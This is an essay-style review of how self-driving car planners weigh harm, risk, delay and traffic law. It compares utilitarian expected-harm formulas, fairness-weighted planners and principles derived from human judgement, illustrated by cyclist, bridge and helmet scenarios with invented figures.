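# Naturalistic and algorithmic ethics for self-driving cars: deriving moral principles from human judgement and conduct

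## What a self-driving car has to decide

A self-driving car, or autonomous vehicle, is a vehicle whose software performs the whole driving task, at least under set conditions. The term covers Levels 4 and 5 on the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale, at which the vehicle needs no human to step in (Lim and Taeihagh, *Algorithmic Decision-Making in AVs*, 2019). Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was running driverless taxis in 14 American cities by September 2026 (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). Waymo (2026) reports 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June, with 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than its benchmark for human drivers. The ethics of self-driving cars concerns how the software should weigh harm, risk, delay and traffic law against one another, and where its principles for doing so should come from.

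Most of these trade-offs arise in ordinary traffic, when no crash is imminent. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, put one such case to experts. A car is taking a passenger to an important morning meeting and, at its present speed, will arrive on time in 20 minutes. It comes up behind a cyclist riding at half that speed. Solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into the opposite lane, which is empty, and there is no safe passing zone in sight. Waiting behind the cyclist would make the passenger late. Crossing the lines would break the law and carry a small risk of meeting an oncoming vehicle. Squeezing past inside the lane would put the cyclist at risk. Human drivers decide this on the spot and may decide differently from one another, but a car company has to decide for every vehicle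 that runs its software.

A crash dilemma is a case in which harm is unavoidable and the car's action determines who suffers it. In the example that opens *Ethics of Self-driving Cars* (2022), by Arfini, Spinelli and Chiffi, a huge beam falls in front of a car on a high-speed road. Swerving left kills a motorcyclist without a helmet, swerving right probably kills a motorcyclist with one, and going straight kills the passenger. Arfini and colleagues later use the case to argue against cars that only minimise harm.

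### The planning cycle

The same software handles the cyclist and the beam. Lim and Taeihagh divide it into three parts. Perception builds a picture of the surroundings from sensor data, planning chooses a route, a manoeuvre and an exact path, and control converts the path into steering angles and speeds. The choices that matter here are made in planning.

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a planner that generates many candidate paths from the car's current position. A neural network predicts where other road users will go, as a probability distribution around their most likely course. For each candidate path, the planner then calculates the risk to every road user by multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity,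 keeps only those at the highest level available, calculates a cost for each and executes the one with the lowest cost. It repeats this process at each time step.

The time steps are short. In simulations for *Prediction Horizon Requirements for Automated Driving* (2024), the planner's target was 20 new paths a second. When heavier computation slowed it to fewer than 10, the car's acceleration oscillated and its braking became uncomfortable. At 10 to 20 paths a second, a five-second overtaking manoeuvre involves 50 to 100 separate choices, each of which can reverse the last.

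Recent planners learn much of this process from data but often keep its structure. Many are "end-to-end", meaning that a single neural network turns sensor data into a path. *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) reports that these planners still typically generate a set of candidate paths, score each one and return the highest scorer. Commercial designs vary more. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo's system keeps objects, predictions and proposed paths in a form that other software can check, according to the company's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025).

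A generate-and-score planner needs no special machinery for a crash dilemma. Xu and colleagues point out that if every candidate is poor, the planner still returns the best of them. In the fallen beam case, all three candidates are terrible, but one will have the highest score whether or not anyone thought about motorcyclists and helmets.

### Where moral choices enter

A human driver facing a crash decides in the moment, but a self-driving car follows logic that somebody wrote months or years earlier, as the transport researcher Noah Goodall observed in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2014). The car's developers shape the outcome through the score, the constraints and the training data.

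The score is the most visible of them. *PlanWAM* (2026), a research planner, ranks its candidates by a formula equivalent to this one:

score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C)

Each abbreviation is a predicted sub-score between 0 and 1. NC is for avoiding at-fault collisions, DAC for staying on the drivable surface, TTC for keeping a safe time to collision, EP for progress along the route, and C for comfort. The 5, 5 and 2 work as moral weights, which are numbers that set how much each feature counts in a decision, even though they look like engineering settings.

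Some invented figures for the cyclist case show how. Suppose waiting earns full marks except for progress, where it gets 0.5, so its score is 5 + 2.5 + 2, or 9.5. Overtaking earns full marks for progress and comfort, 0.9 for time to collision, and some figure q for avoiding an at-fault collision. Its score is 11.5 × q, so the car overtakes whenever q is above about 0.83. If q were a true probability, the car would overtake the bicycle even with up to a 17 per cent chance of an at-fault collision. Nobody would knowingly choose that trade. The formula is meant to rank paths on a benchmark, not to state anyone's values, but it still trades collisions against progress. It also leaves out driving direction, which the planner predicts separately, so using the oncoming lane carries no penalty in itself. A later version of the benchmark adds driving direction, traffic lights and lane keeping.

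Somebody must also decide whose risk to count and how to measure harm. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) sets out an "egoistic" cost, which counts only the risk that others pose to the car, an "altruistic" cost, which counts only the risk the car poses to others, and a "collective" cost, which averages the two. Passing close to a cyclist has a low egoistic cost, since a bicycle can do little damage to the people inside a car. On measuring harm, Goodall considers working out the possible outcomes and their probabilities the most technically complex part of a crash decision, and assigning a severity to each outcome the hardest part morally, because it reduces death, injury and property damage to one comparable number. Geisslinger and colleagues estimate harm from speed, mass, angle and area of impact, and deliberately leave out age and gender. They also decline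 to fix the weights in their cost function. They argue that the weights should come from a social consensus among road users, and set them equal for their simulations.

Constraints are limits that the car may never break, or may break only in an emergency. Geisslinger and colleagues set a maximum acceptable risk. If every available path exceeds it, the planner ignores speed and comfort and chooses by risk alone. In their example, overtaking a cyclist would exceed the limit and staying behind would not, so the car stays behind however much time it loses. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate layer of software in its cars that checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Deciding how strict such limits should be is a moral decision. For example, a planner that never crossed double yellow lines would follow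 the cyclist for as long as the lines lasted.

Training data are the hardest of the three to inspect. Waymo at first relied heavily on recordings of human driving. Its driverless miles now far exceed those recordings, and the software also learns in simulation from rewards and penalties. A second learned system, the Critic, flags undesirable driving based on safety, traffic law, smoothness and comfort. Whoever decides what the Critic should flag is therefore setting a standard of good driving, even if nobody writes it down as a rule. Data can also introduce standards that nobody chose. Lim and Taeihagh warn that software may pick up correlations with a pedestrian's age, gender or health and shift risk onto some groups. Goodall worries that a manufacturer could hide a preference for its own passengers inside a neural network, where only long-term crash statistics would reveal it.

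### Three moral theories and the trolley case

Debates about what the score and the constraints should contain draw on three traditions in moral philosophy. Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, counting everyone affected equally. A utilitarian behind the cyclist would weigh the minutes saved against the small chances of injury, and cross the lines if the expected benefit were greater than the expected harm.

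Deontology is the view that some duties and prohibitions bind people even when breaking them would do more good. A deontologist might stay behind the cyclist because the law forbids crossing, or might refuse to target either motorcyclist.

Virtue ethics defines the right act as what a person with character traits such as patience, courage and consideration would do. Such a driver gives a cyclist room, and can also tell when patience has turned into timidity.

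Writers on crash dilemmas usually use the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. The driver of a runaway tram can only choose which of two narrow tracks it takes. Five workmen are on one track and a single workman is on the other, and the tram will kill anyone in its way. Foot assumed people would say "without hesitation" that the driver should steer towards the one. She compared this with a judge who can stop a murderous riot only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. The puzzle is why most people find the judge's choice appalling when it also exchanges one life for several.

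Foot wanted to know what explains the difference, and she examined the doctrine of double effect, usually traced to Thomas Aquinas. As Arfini and colleagues summarise it, the doctrine forbids doing something bad intentionally in order to bring about good, but sometimes permits a good act that has bad consequences. The tram driver's plan would still succeed if the one man leapt clear, whereas the judge's plan fails unless the innocent man is punished. The tram case was thus first used to test a principle about intention, and the driver's choice was the uncontroversial half of the comparison.

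The trolley problem, later adopted as a model of what self-driving cars will face, fits their situation imperfectly. Foot's driver knows exactly who will die on each track, whereas a car that relies on machine learning can only predict outcomes, with varying confidence. Arfini and colleagues conclude that the trolley problem is of little help with the risks and uncertainties of daily traffic, though still a good way to examine moral intuitions. Their own beam case includes a little uncertainty, since the helmeted rider only "probably" dies.

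### Two approaches and two misleading labels

A self-driving car's principles can come from a moral theory. An aggregate-welfare algorithm, for example, applies utilitarianism by scoring each possible action and choosing the one with the highest score. The score is the expected sum of benefits and harms to everyone affected, meaning that each outcome is weighted by its probability. The designer supplies the principle, then has to find numbers for the benefits and harms.

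The alternative is a naturalistic approach, meaning any method that derives a car's moral principles from how people judge or act. Goodall made an early case for trying this by comparing it to machine translation. For years translation software relied on language rules written by experts, and programs that learned from examples did much better. Goodall suggested that ethics may be similar because people can often recognise a right action without being able to state the rule behind it.

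Naturalistic approaches and welfare maximisation both end in an algorithm, so calling only the second "algorithmic" is misleading. If researchers infer from a survey how heavily people weigh injury against lawbreaking, an engineer can put that number into the same scoring step that an aggregate-welfare algorithm would use. The approaches differ in where the number comes from and what justifies using it.

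"Naturalistic" is more ambiguous because it has two established meanings. In metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what could justify them, ethical naturalism is the view that moral norms are rooted in facts that science can study. Arfini and colleagues adopt a version of this view from the philosopher William Casebeer. They nonetheless reject purely descriptive methods such as the Moral Machine experiment, which gathered about 40 million online choices about crash dilemmas, and argue that it would be unethical for a car to select its victims by majority preference. In traffic research, "naturalistic driving" refers to a way of collecting data. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, for example, fitted cars with sensors and recorded how its test subjects drove on public roads. Training a car on such recordings doesn't require any view in metaethics, and an ethical naturalist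 may consider them a poor guide to right and wrong.

### Judgement data and conduct data

A naturalistic approach can draw on two kinds of evidence. Judgement data are records of what people say is right or acceptable, from surveys, ratings or forced choices. Conduct data are records of what people do, in a simulator or on the road. For example, researchers can collect judgement data by asking drivers whether a car may cross the double yellow lines on a particular road to pass a cyclist, and conduct data by filming the same drivers on that road. The two kinds of data may disagree.

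Goodall warned that a system that learns from behaviour may copy what people do instead of what they believe to be right. For example, a driver about to crash might escape by pushing a neighbouring car into oncoming traffic, which is realistic but, in Goodall's view, not ethical. Goodall proposed having people score possible actions as more or less ethical, without the time pressure of a real crash. This produces judgement data, but the people giving the scores have nothing at stake.

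Conduct data also have to be interpreted before they can be used to teach a car about ethics. The Virginia Tech researchers set thresholds in their sensor readings to detect near-crashes, but they kept picking up the flying pass, in which a driver comes up fast behind a stopped queue and switches abruptly into an empty turning lane. The sensor readings for the two were often indistinguishable, so the researchers had to check the video for signs of alarm on the driver's face.

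## Choosing the action with the greatest expected welfare

An aggregate-welfare algorithm takes the action with the greatest expected welfare:

expected welfare of action a = Σ P(o | a) × ΔW(i, o), summed over every outcome o and every person i

P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the car takes action a, and ΔW(i, o) is the resulting change in person i's welfare, which is negative for injuries and delays. Since almost everything at stake in a crash is a loss, engineers usually reverse the sign and have the car minimise expected harm. In 2014, Goodall proposed a version of this, a "primitive" formula that multiplies the severity of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results for each path.

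### Three paths on a bridge

In Goodall's example, a self-driving car is on a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into the car's lane. The car has three options. It can swerve off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash but involves nobody else. It can hit the bus head-on, which causes a moderate crash for both vehicles. Or it can try to squeeze past on the right. Nobody is hurt if the bus driver steers back in time, but this is unlikely, and otherwise the vehicles clip each other at the corner, which tends to injure people more badly than a full frontal collision.

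Goodall gives no figures, so the ones below are invented. Harm is scored from 0 (unhurt) to 100 (dead). The car has one passenger, and the bus has only its driver, who has a 20 per cent chance of steering back.

| Path | What happens | Harm to car passenger | Harm to bus driver | Expected total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the bridge | Severe crash, certain | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Hit the bus head-on | Moderate crash, certain | 40 | 10 | 50 |
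| Squeeze past | No crash (20%) or severe crash (80%) | 0 or 70 | 0 or 20 | 0.8 × 90 = 72 |

The car steers into the bus, because 50 is the lowest total. Now let p be the chance that the bus driver steers back, with everything else unchanged. Squeezing past has an expected harm of 90 × (1 − p), which drops below 50 once p exceeds about 0.44. A change in p from 43 to 45 per cent is therefore enough to make the car squeeze past instead of steering into the bus.

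Goodall also asks whether the number of passengers on the bus matters, and under this rule it does. Suppose there are four, and a head-on collision would do each of them 10 points of harm, the same as the bus driver. The total for hitting the bus rises to 90 and the total for squeezing past rises to 136, but the total for leaving the bridge stays at 80. The car therefore drives its own passenger off the bridge, doubling that person's harm from 40 to 80, to spare five people a light injury each. A utilitarian accepts this because only the total harm matters, so anyone who finds it unfair must appeal to something other than the total.

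### What the designer has to supply

The expected-welfare formula cannot be used to choose an action until somebody supplies predictions, a scale for measuring harm, a list of the people who count, and a figure for how much delay is as bad as a given injury.

The predictions have to be fast as well as accurate. Lim and Taeihagh point out that a utilitarian car must work out every available action and its consequences in a very short time, from sensor data that may be late or wrong. On the bridge, an error of two percentage points could change which crash happens. Speed is easier to achieve than accuracy. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026) describes a method that runs fast enough for real-time planning and combines the probability of a collision with its severity, which depends on how the vehicles collide.

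Money is the obvious scale for harm, since insurers already publish damage estimates, but Goodall points out that a car that minimised cost would hit the cheaper of two vehicles. If the car minimised injury instead, it would target people who had paid for protection, by aiming for the vehicle with the better safety rating or the motorcyclist with a helmet. Goodall also cites American crash statistics. When a man and a woman of similar age collide, the woman is 28 per cent more likely to die, and a 70-year-old driver is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old. A car that could judge age and sex from its cameras would therefore save lives, on average, by steering towards young men.

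Designers can avoid this by withholding the information, but doing so increases expected harm. Germany's 2017 ethical rules allow a car to minimise damage but forbid it to discriminate by personal characteristics. Lim and Taeihagh note that this prohibition may make the car worse at minimising damage.

Designers can easily make a mistake about whose welfare to count and not notice. The 2022 planner by Geisslinger and colleagues includes every detected road user's risk, but its terms for mobility and comfort describe only the car's own trip. If the car drives slowly behind a cyclist, the planner doesn't count the time lost by drivers queuing behind the car, which a true welfare sum would include.

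Self-driving cars must weigh delay against injury far more often than they face crash dilemmas. Suppose that overtaking the cyclist saves the passenger five minutes and carries a one-in-a-million chance of seriously injuring the cyclist. If the designer treats a serious injury as equivalent to one million lost minutes, or about two years, the expected harm is one minute and the car overtakes. At ten million minutes, or about 19 years, the expected harm is ten minutes and the car stays behind. A fleet that overtook in a million such cases would save five million minutes and could expect to injure one cyclist seriously. Few people would like choosing this number, but a car that could never expose anyone to harm might never leave the driveway, as Goodall says of a literal reading of Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics.

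### The case for the rule

The rule is morally attractive because everybody counts equally. In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović quotes John Stuart Mill's requirement that people be "as strictly impartial as a disinterested and benevolent spectator" between their own happiness and that of others. A car that follows the rule gives its owner's welfare no more weight than that of a stranger on a bicycle.

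The practical attraction of this rule is fewer injuries. The expected harm from a million decisions is the sum of the expected harms from each, so a fleet that always takes the option with the least expected harm also has the lowest expected total. This depends on accurate predictions and on each decision leaving later situations unchanged. The second condition can fail because some riders may stop wearing helmets if cars spare those without them, an incentive that Lim and Taeihagh also mention.

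A low total also doesn't show who bears the harm. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, warns that a system built to minimise the number of crashes might move danger from the people inside vehicles to the people outside them. An aggregate-welfare algorithm would count the harm to both groups, but it would still shift the danger whenever the people inside gained more than the people outside lost.

The rule is also easy to state and check. After a crash, an investigator could take the probabilities and harm values from the car's log, repeat the sum and see whether the car chose the path with the lowest total. Goodall wanted developers, lawyers, transport engineers and ethicists to agree on an open standard for minimising damage, so that carmakers could not secretly favour their own passengers. Under the standard, a car would choose injury over death and property damage over injury. If such rules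 didn't determine what to do, the car would use a safety metric, perhaps starting from the value-of-life estimates used in medicine. If the right action was still uncertain, it would brake and evade.

Goodall's standard would also protect vulnerable road users "foremost". Giving one group priority departs from pure utilitarianism, which sums everyone's welfare. Goodall called consequentialist approaches so rigid that they produce actions many people find reprehensible, and planned to add machine learning later, keeping the agreed rules as its limits.

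### One setting for every car

Research that Bracanović cites suggests that people approve of cars that minimise casualties but would rather ride in one that protects them. A manufacturer could respond by letting each owner choose. In 2017 the ethicists Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued that this would leave everybody less safe because it creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, yet all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

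In *Autonomous cars*, a slide presentation of their paper, Pan (2022) summarises an example with three people in two cars, where each person is equally likely to be in either car. Selfish settings produce 1.5 expected deaths, and a setting that minimises harm produces 1. These figures follow if two people share one car, the third rides alone, and everyone in one of the cars must die. When both cars are selfish, each is equally likely to be the one that survives, so the expected number of deaths is the average of one and two. When both minimise harm, the person riding alone always dies. Somebody who doesn't know which seat they will have therefore has a one-in-two chance of dying if the cars are selfish and a one-in-three chance if they minimise harm.

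Everybody would prefer the second world, but nobody has a reason to help create it. Even if all the other cars minimise harm, a person can still lower her own risk by setting her car to protect her. As Bracanović explains the argument, people who started with the unselfish setting would realise that others were taking advantage of them, and would switch. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the state must impose a single setting, which they sum up as "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

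Their argument is contractarian: it justifies a rule by showing that self-interested people would agree to it. It therefore gives people who reject utilitarianism a reason to accept a utilitarian setting. Its weak point is the assumption that everyone is equally likely to be in each seat. In the three-person example, a person who always travels alone is certain to die under the mandatory setting but has an even chance of surviving under selfish settings. That person would need a moral reason to agree, because the mandatory setting is against their self-interest.

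Bracanović rejects the mandatory setting for two reasons. The first, which comes from Immanuel Kant, is that the state would be using the people it sacrificed merely as means, without their consent, and a majority vote would not make that right. The second is utilitarian. Most utilitarians oppose killing a healthy hospital patient to save five others with the organs, partly because people would become afraid of hospitals, and a public policy of sacrificing passengers might cause similar fear. But how much fear it would cause is an empirical question, and the comparison is imperfect because the healthy patient was in no danger until the doctors intervened, whereas the car passenger on the bridge already faces a crash.

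Bracanović wants cars to have no ethics settings, meaning no programmed rule for choosing one life over another. Such a car would still have to do something in a crash. Hölzer argues that the default should be braking, not swerving. In Goodall's bridge scenario, a car that braked in its lane would collide head-on with the bus, however many people were aboard.

### A planner that adds fairness to the sum

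Geisslinger and colleagues gave their 2022 planner several principles because they considered total risk an inadequate guide to fairness. As far as they knew, the planner was the first ethical path-planning algorithm to follow the recommendations of the European Commission's expert group.

The planner begins with harm. For a collision between road users A and B, it first estimates how abruptly A's speed would change:

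Δv of A = (mass of B ÷ combined mass) × closing speed

The closing speed depends on the speeds of both road users and the angle between their paths. If a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 10 metres a second hits the back of a cyclist doing 5, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 100 kilograms, the cyclist's speed changes by about 4.7 metres a second and the car's by 0.3. A curve fitted to American crash records converts each change in speed and the area of impact into the probability of at least a serious injury, which is the harm score, H. There are separate curves for protected road users, such as people in cars, and unprotected ones, such as cyclists.

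The planner multiplies H by the probability of a collision at each moment along a path. Each person's risk for the whole path is the highest of these products. Adding them up would be wrong, since the chances of hitting the same cyclist at successive moments are not independent. The risks then enter this cost function:

risk cost = w₁ × total risk + w₂ × inequality + w₃ × worst harm − w₁ × responsibility

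The planner adds costs for mobility and comfort. The maximum acceptable risk stays outside the sum, as a limit.

| Principle | What the planner calculates | Utilitarian? |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk | The average risk across all road users | Yes |
| Equality | The average gap in risk between pairs of road users | No |
| Concern for the worst off | The greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely | No |
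| Responsibility | A discount on the risk of people who created the danger | No |
| Maximum acceptable risk | A limit on the risk a path may carry | No |

Using an average instead of a sum makes no difference when the same people are present on every path, but the equality term makes a large difference. Suppose one path gives the car's passenger a risk of 0.02 and a cyclist 0.06, and another gives both 0.06. Assume the worst possible harm is the same on both paths and nobody is at fault. With equal weights, the first path's penalty is 0.04 for average risk plus 0.04 for the gap, or 0.08. The second path's penalty is 0.06 for average risk and nothing for the gap. The planner therefore chooses the second path, which is worse for the passenger and no better for the cyclist. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality, and it does not apply to a welfare sum.

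Concern for the worst off comes from the philosopher John Rawls. The term that represents this concern ignores probability, so an unlikely but terrible collision counts as much as a likely one. Geisslinger and colleagues include an exponent to shrink the term.

To assign responsibility, the planner maps the area each road user could legally reach. If a collision would happen outside a road user's area, that person bears some responsibility and their risk counts for less. The discount never reaches 100 per cent, so the car never ignores anyone. Motor vehicles receive a small discount even when their drivers behave perfectly, because their mass endangers others. The discount is partly utilitarian, since it is meant to discourage pedestrians from stepping out in front of cars they know will stop. But within a single decision, a utilitarian sum would count a careless pedestrian's injury in full.

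Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) responded to the planner in a published comment, *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, they objected that some of the principles it combines had been taken out of context and could directly oppose one another in certain scenarios. How such conflicts are resolved depends on the weights given to the principles, which the planner leaves open.

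Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios from cities, country roads and motorways in the United States, Europe and China. Some came from recorded traffic and others were built by hand to be dangerous. The team compared the planner with a "selfish" one that minimised only the car's own risk and a "standard" one that ignored risk. They switched off the responsibility term because the simulated road users did not react to the car.

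Most risks were close to zero, so the analysis focused on the 100 highest for each group of road users. The ethical planner left the car with about the same risk as the selfish one did and considerably reduced the risk to other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, though they remained the most at risk. In the crashes that occurred, the ethical planner was no longer clearly better for pedestrians and cyclists than the selfish one. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate risk estimates and the small number of crashes.

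The comparison also lacks a planner that only minimises total risk. Without one, nobody can tell whether the fairness terms protected the cyclists or whether including the risk to cyclists in the total was enough.

### Planners from 2025 and 2026

*Considering Perspectives* (2026) comes closer to answering that. Its "collective" planner averages the two sides' risk and has no term for equality or the worst off. Across 683 simulated scenarios, it put the car at 7.5 to 8.7 per cent more risk than an egoistic planner did, and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. A planner can therefore shift risk away from other people without an equality term. Counting only other people's risk produced the highest total risk, because it put the car at much greater risk and often reduced other people's risk little further.

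The planner in *Considering Perspectives* also estimates how uncertain others are about what the car will do next and includes that uncertainty in the sum, whereas Geisslinger and colleagues rely on the car's own predictions. Cutting in from a driver's blind spot therefore scores as risky even if the car has calculated that it will fit. In one merging scenario, the car took a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its movements well and waited for a wider one when they could not. The researchers set these levels of uncertainty by hand because models of how others see a self-driving car are still at an early stage.

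In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) took the terms for total risk, equality and worst harm from Geisslinger and colleagues but trained a neural network to apply them. The network learned by trial and error in 1,300 traffic scenarios recorded by Waymo. It received 25 points for arriving, lost 10 for hitting a vehicle, and lost 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. It also lost 15 for driving off the road, so these points alone penalised hitting a pedestrian no more than leaving the road.

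A separate constraint covers moral considerations. The network maximises its points while keeping its expected ethical cost below a limit, and training adjusts the penalty for exceeding that limit. The designer therefore chooses how much ethical cost to tolerate, and training determines how much weight that cost gets relative to progress.

Li and Okhrin tested the result in 75 scenarios that the network had not seen. These are the average risks at the strictest limit:

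| Version | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| No ethical cost | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Selfish cost | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Ethical cost | 0.029 | 0.071 |

Even the selfish version was much safer for others than the one with no ethical cost, since a car that avoids collisions to protect itself also protects the other party. The further gain from the ethical cost is less certain. The spread around 0.071 was as large as that value, and at the loosest limit the selfish version had the lower risk to the car. At the strictest limit, a simpler network trained with the same constraint put others at more risk under the ethical cost than under the selfish one.

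In one test scenario, the car was behind a cyclist on a two-way road with heavy oncoming traffic. The version with no ethical cost tried to overtake and left the cyclist very little room, while the ethical version stayed behind.

*A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) also uses the example of a cyclist on a narrow road. Its planner adds up weighted penalties for path length, smoothness, clearance from obstacles and traffic rules, and a supervising layer based on human reasons can trigger a new plan. Because traffic rules have their own weight, breaking the law counts against a path even when it harms nobody. An aggregate-welfare algorithm penalises crossing the double yellow lines only for the harm or delay likely to result.

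## The argument that welfare maximisation is too rigid for traffic

Goodall's charge of rigidity has had several successors. Arfini and colleagues reject a "solely utilitarian" car because of what it would do in certain crashes and how people would respond. Dubljević (2020), in *Toward Implementing the ADC Model of Moral Judgment in Autonomous Vehicles*, adds that attackers could plan around the rigidity of its software. Together, the objections make an argument in four steps:

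1. An aggregate-welfare algorithm ranks actions only by their expected welfare, using a function that its designers fixed in advance.
2. What is right in traffic also depends on features that the function leaves out, and other people adapt to the car.
3. The car cannot predict outcomes well enough in the time available.
4. So the car will act wrongly when circumstances shift.

Rigidity here means failing to respond to a morally relevant feature or change of circumstance. A car could be rigid in at least four ways, which need different replies.

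| Kind of rigidity | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed values | A weight stays the same when it should change | A minute's delay counts the same for a commuter and for a patient in an ambulance |
| Missing features | The function leaves out something that matters morally | The car ignores the fact that a truck driver is attacking people |
| Exploitable predictability | People learn what the car will do and take advantage | Pedestrians step out in front of a car that always stops |
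| Limits of computation | The car cannot find the best action in time | The car misjudges whether an oncoming bus will steer back |

### Fixed values and fixed rules

Step 1 is true, but a fixed function does not produce fixed behaviour. In *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, Lin (2016) imagines a self-driving car meeting a school bus that is partly in its lane on a narrow cliff road. The car can brake and hit the bus, which endangers 28 children, the bus driver and its own passenger, or drive off the cliff and kill only its passenger. If each of the 30 people had a one-in-ten chance of dying in the collision, the expected number of deaths would be three, so the car would drive off the cliff. If the other vehicle were a car carrying five people, the same odds would give 0.6 expected deaths, so the self-driving car would stay on the road. The function is the same in both cases, and a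 planner applies it to new sensor data at every time step.

The simulation study *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022) varied the car's initial speed and the numbers of pedestrians and occupants. The utilitarian controller chose the path with the least severe injuries in every scenario. This shows the controller adapting to the circumstances, but it is weak evidence that the controller acted rightly, because the researchers judged it by the same quantity it was designed to minimise.

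Fixed rules adapt less well than human judgement. *The Ethics of Autonomous Cars*, an article in *The Atlantic*, describes a small branch sticking out into a road with no oncoming traffic. A human driver would drift over the double yellow line to pass it, but a car that never crosses that line might stop dead and cause a crash behind it. Programmers could add an exception for branches, but Goodall considered this somewhat futile, since cars will keep meeting freak accidents and new road designs.

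Lin gives a similar case about the seemingly harmless rule that a car should avoid a collision if it can do so safely. The car is waiting at a junction while children cross in front of it, and a pickup truck is about to hit it from behind. The car turns right to avoid the truck, which then hits the children. If the car had been maximising welfare, including the children's, it would have stayed where it was, and its passenger would have suffered a minor injury.

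Lim and Taeihagh write that when rules conflict, a car that follows them strictly may have to stop, whereas a utilitarian algorithm can easily adjust the probabilities and sizes of the outcomes. Arfini and colleagues, who reject both the rule-based and the utilitarian approach, find that more general rules also fail. A car that is forbidden to discriminate between possible victims and ignores the consequences is in effect choosing at random. A rule that people who impose risks should bear them doesn't determine what the car should do, because everyone on the road imposes some risk, and comparing how much each person imposes means weighing consequences.

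Some of the rigidity that critics attribute to utilitarian cars comes from rules. Dubljević describes a freight truck that has broken down on a country road with a no-passing line, and argues that utilitarian cars would wait behind it endlessly because no lives are in danger. A car that counted only lives would do that, but a welfare sum also includes delay. If a serious injury counts as ten million lost minutes and crossing the line carries a one-in-a-million risk of causing one, as in the cyclist example, the car overtakes once it expects to wait more than ten minutes, unless it must also obey the no-passing rule.

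A narrower objection to fixed values is sound. If designers assign one value to a minute's delay, the car will treat a commuter's minute and an ambulance patient's minute alike. NC State's *What Ethical Models for Autonomous Vehicles Don’t Address*, a press release about Dubljević's paper, gives the example of running a red light to get out of an ambulance's way. The expected-welfare formula can handle this case because it includes the change in each person's welfare, but only if the designers count the patient. A car whose weights came from a survey would need the same correction, since those weights also stay fixed until somebody updates them. Constancy is also not always a fault. Dubljević values human moral judgement for being stable as well as flexible, and few people would want the value of a pedestrian's life to vary with the traffic.

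### Predicting outcomes in time

The strongest support for step 3 comes from the theory of computation. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, examines how quickly the work of solving an ethical problem grows with the problem's size. If a plan can include or omit each of n actions, there are 2ⁿ possible plans. An overtaking manoeuvre with 50 successive choices between speeding up and slowing down has 2⁵⁰ possible sequences, or about a million billion. Calculating exact probabilities from uncertain evidence is also intractable in general, meaning that the time it takes can grow too fast for any realistic computer, and even approximating them can be intractable. Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

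This conclusion covers every kind of moral machine that Stenseke considers. A machine that follows rules may have to check whether they are consistent. This is intractable even in simple logic, and in richer logics no algorithm can do it for every case. Nor can any learning algorithm do well on every task after training on a limited number of examples. These are worst-case results, and Stenseke acknowledges that they may have limited relevance to how well machine learning works in practice. Real planners avoid the problem by scoring a limited set of candidate paths and starting again a fraction of a second later.

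Errors in prediction affect naturalistic approaches too. Even if a survey shows that people consider an injury a thousand times as bad as a minor traffic offence, the car still has to estimate the chance of an injury. A network trained to imitate good drivers may never produce an explicit probability, but it still has to predict what other road users will do. Step 3 is therefore a reason for better sensors and more cautious driving, but not for preferring principles learned from people.

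An error in prediction also does little damage when two options are almost equally good. On Goodall's bridge, with the same invented figures as before, if the chance of the bus steering back were 45 per cent and the car estimated 43, the car would hit the bus. The expected harm would be 50, compared with 49.5 for squeezing past. A large error is more serious. If the true chance were 80 per cent and the car estimated 20, it would still hit the bus, although squeezing past would have reduced the expected harm to 18.

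When predictions are this unreliable, a simple rule such as braking in lane may do better than a fresh calculation. A designer who wants to maximise welfare can therefore adopt such a rule. The designer is then comparing policies rather than single manoeuvres, which matters even more when other people react to the car.

### The motorcyclist with the helmet

Suppose a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, and only one is wearing a helmet. If the risk of death is, say, 0.3 with a helmet and 0.6 without, an algorithm that maximises aggregate welfare will steer the car into the rider with the helmet. Lin objects that this penalises the rider for a responsible decision and may encourage others to ride without helmets. Sales of cars known for safety, such as Volvos, may similarly decline if crash software steers towards them.

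The algorithm in this example takes everyone else's behaviour as given and picks the action that maximises welfare in each case. Designers could instead choose the rule for the whole fleet that maximises welfare, taking into account how people would behave under each rule. Philosophers make a similar distinction between act and rule utilitarianism.

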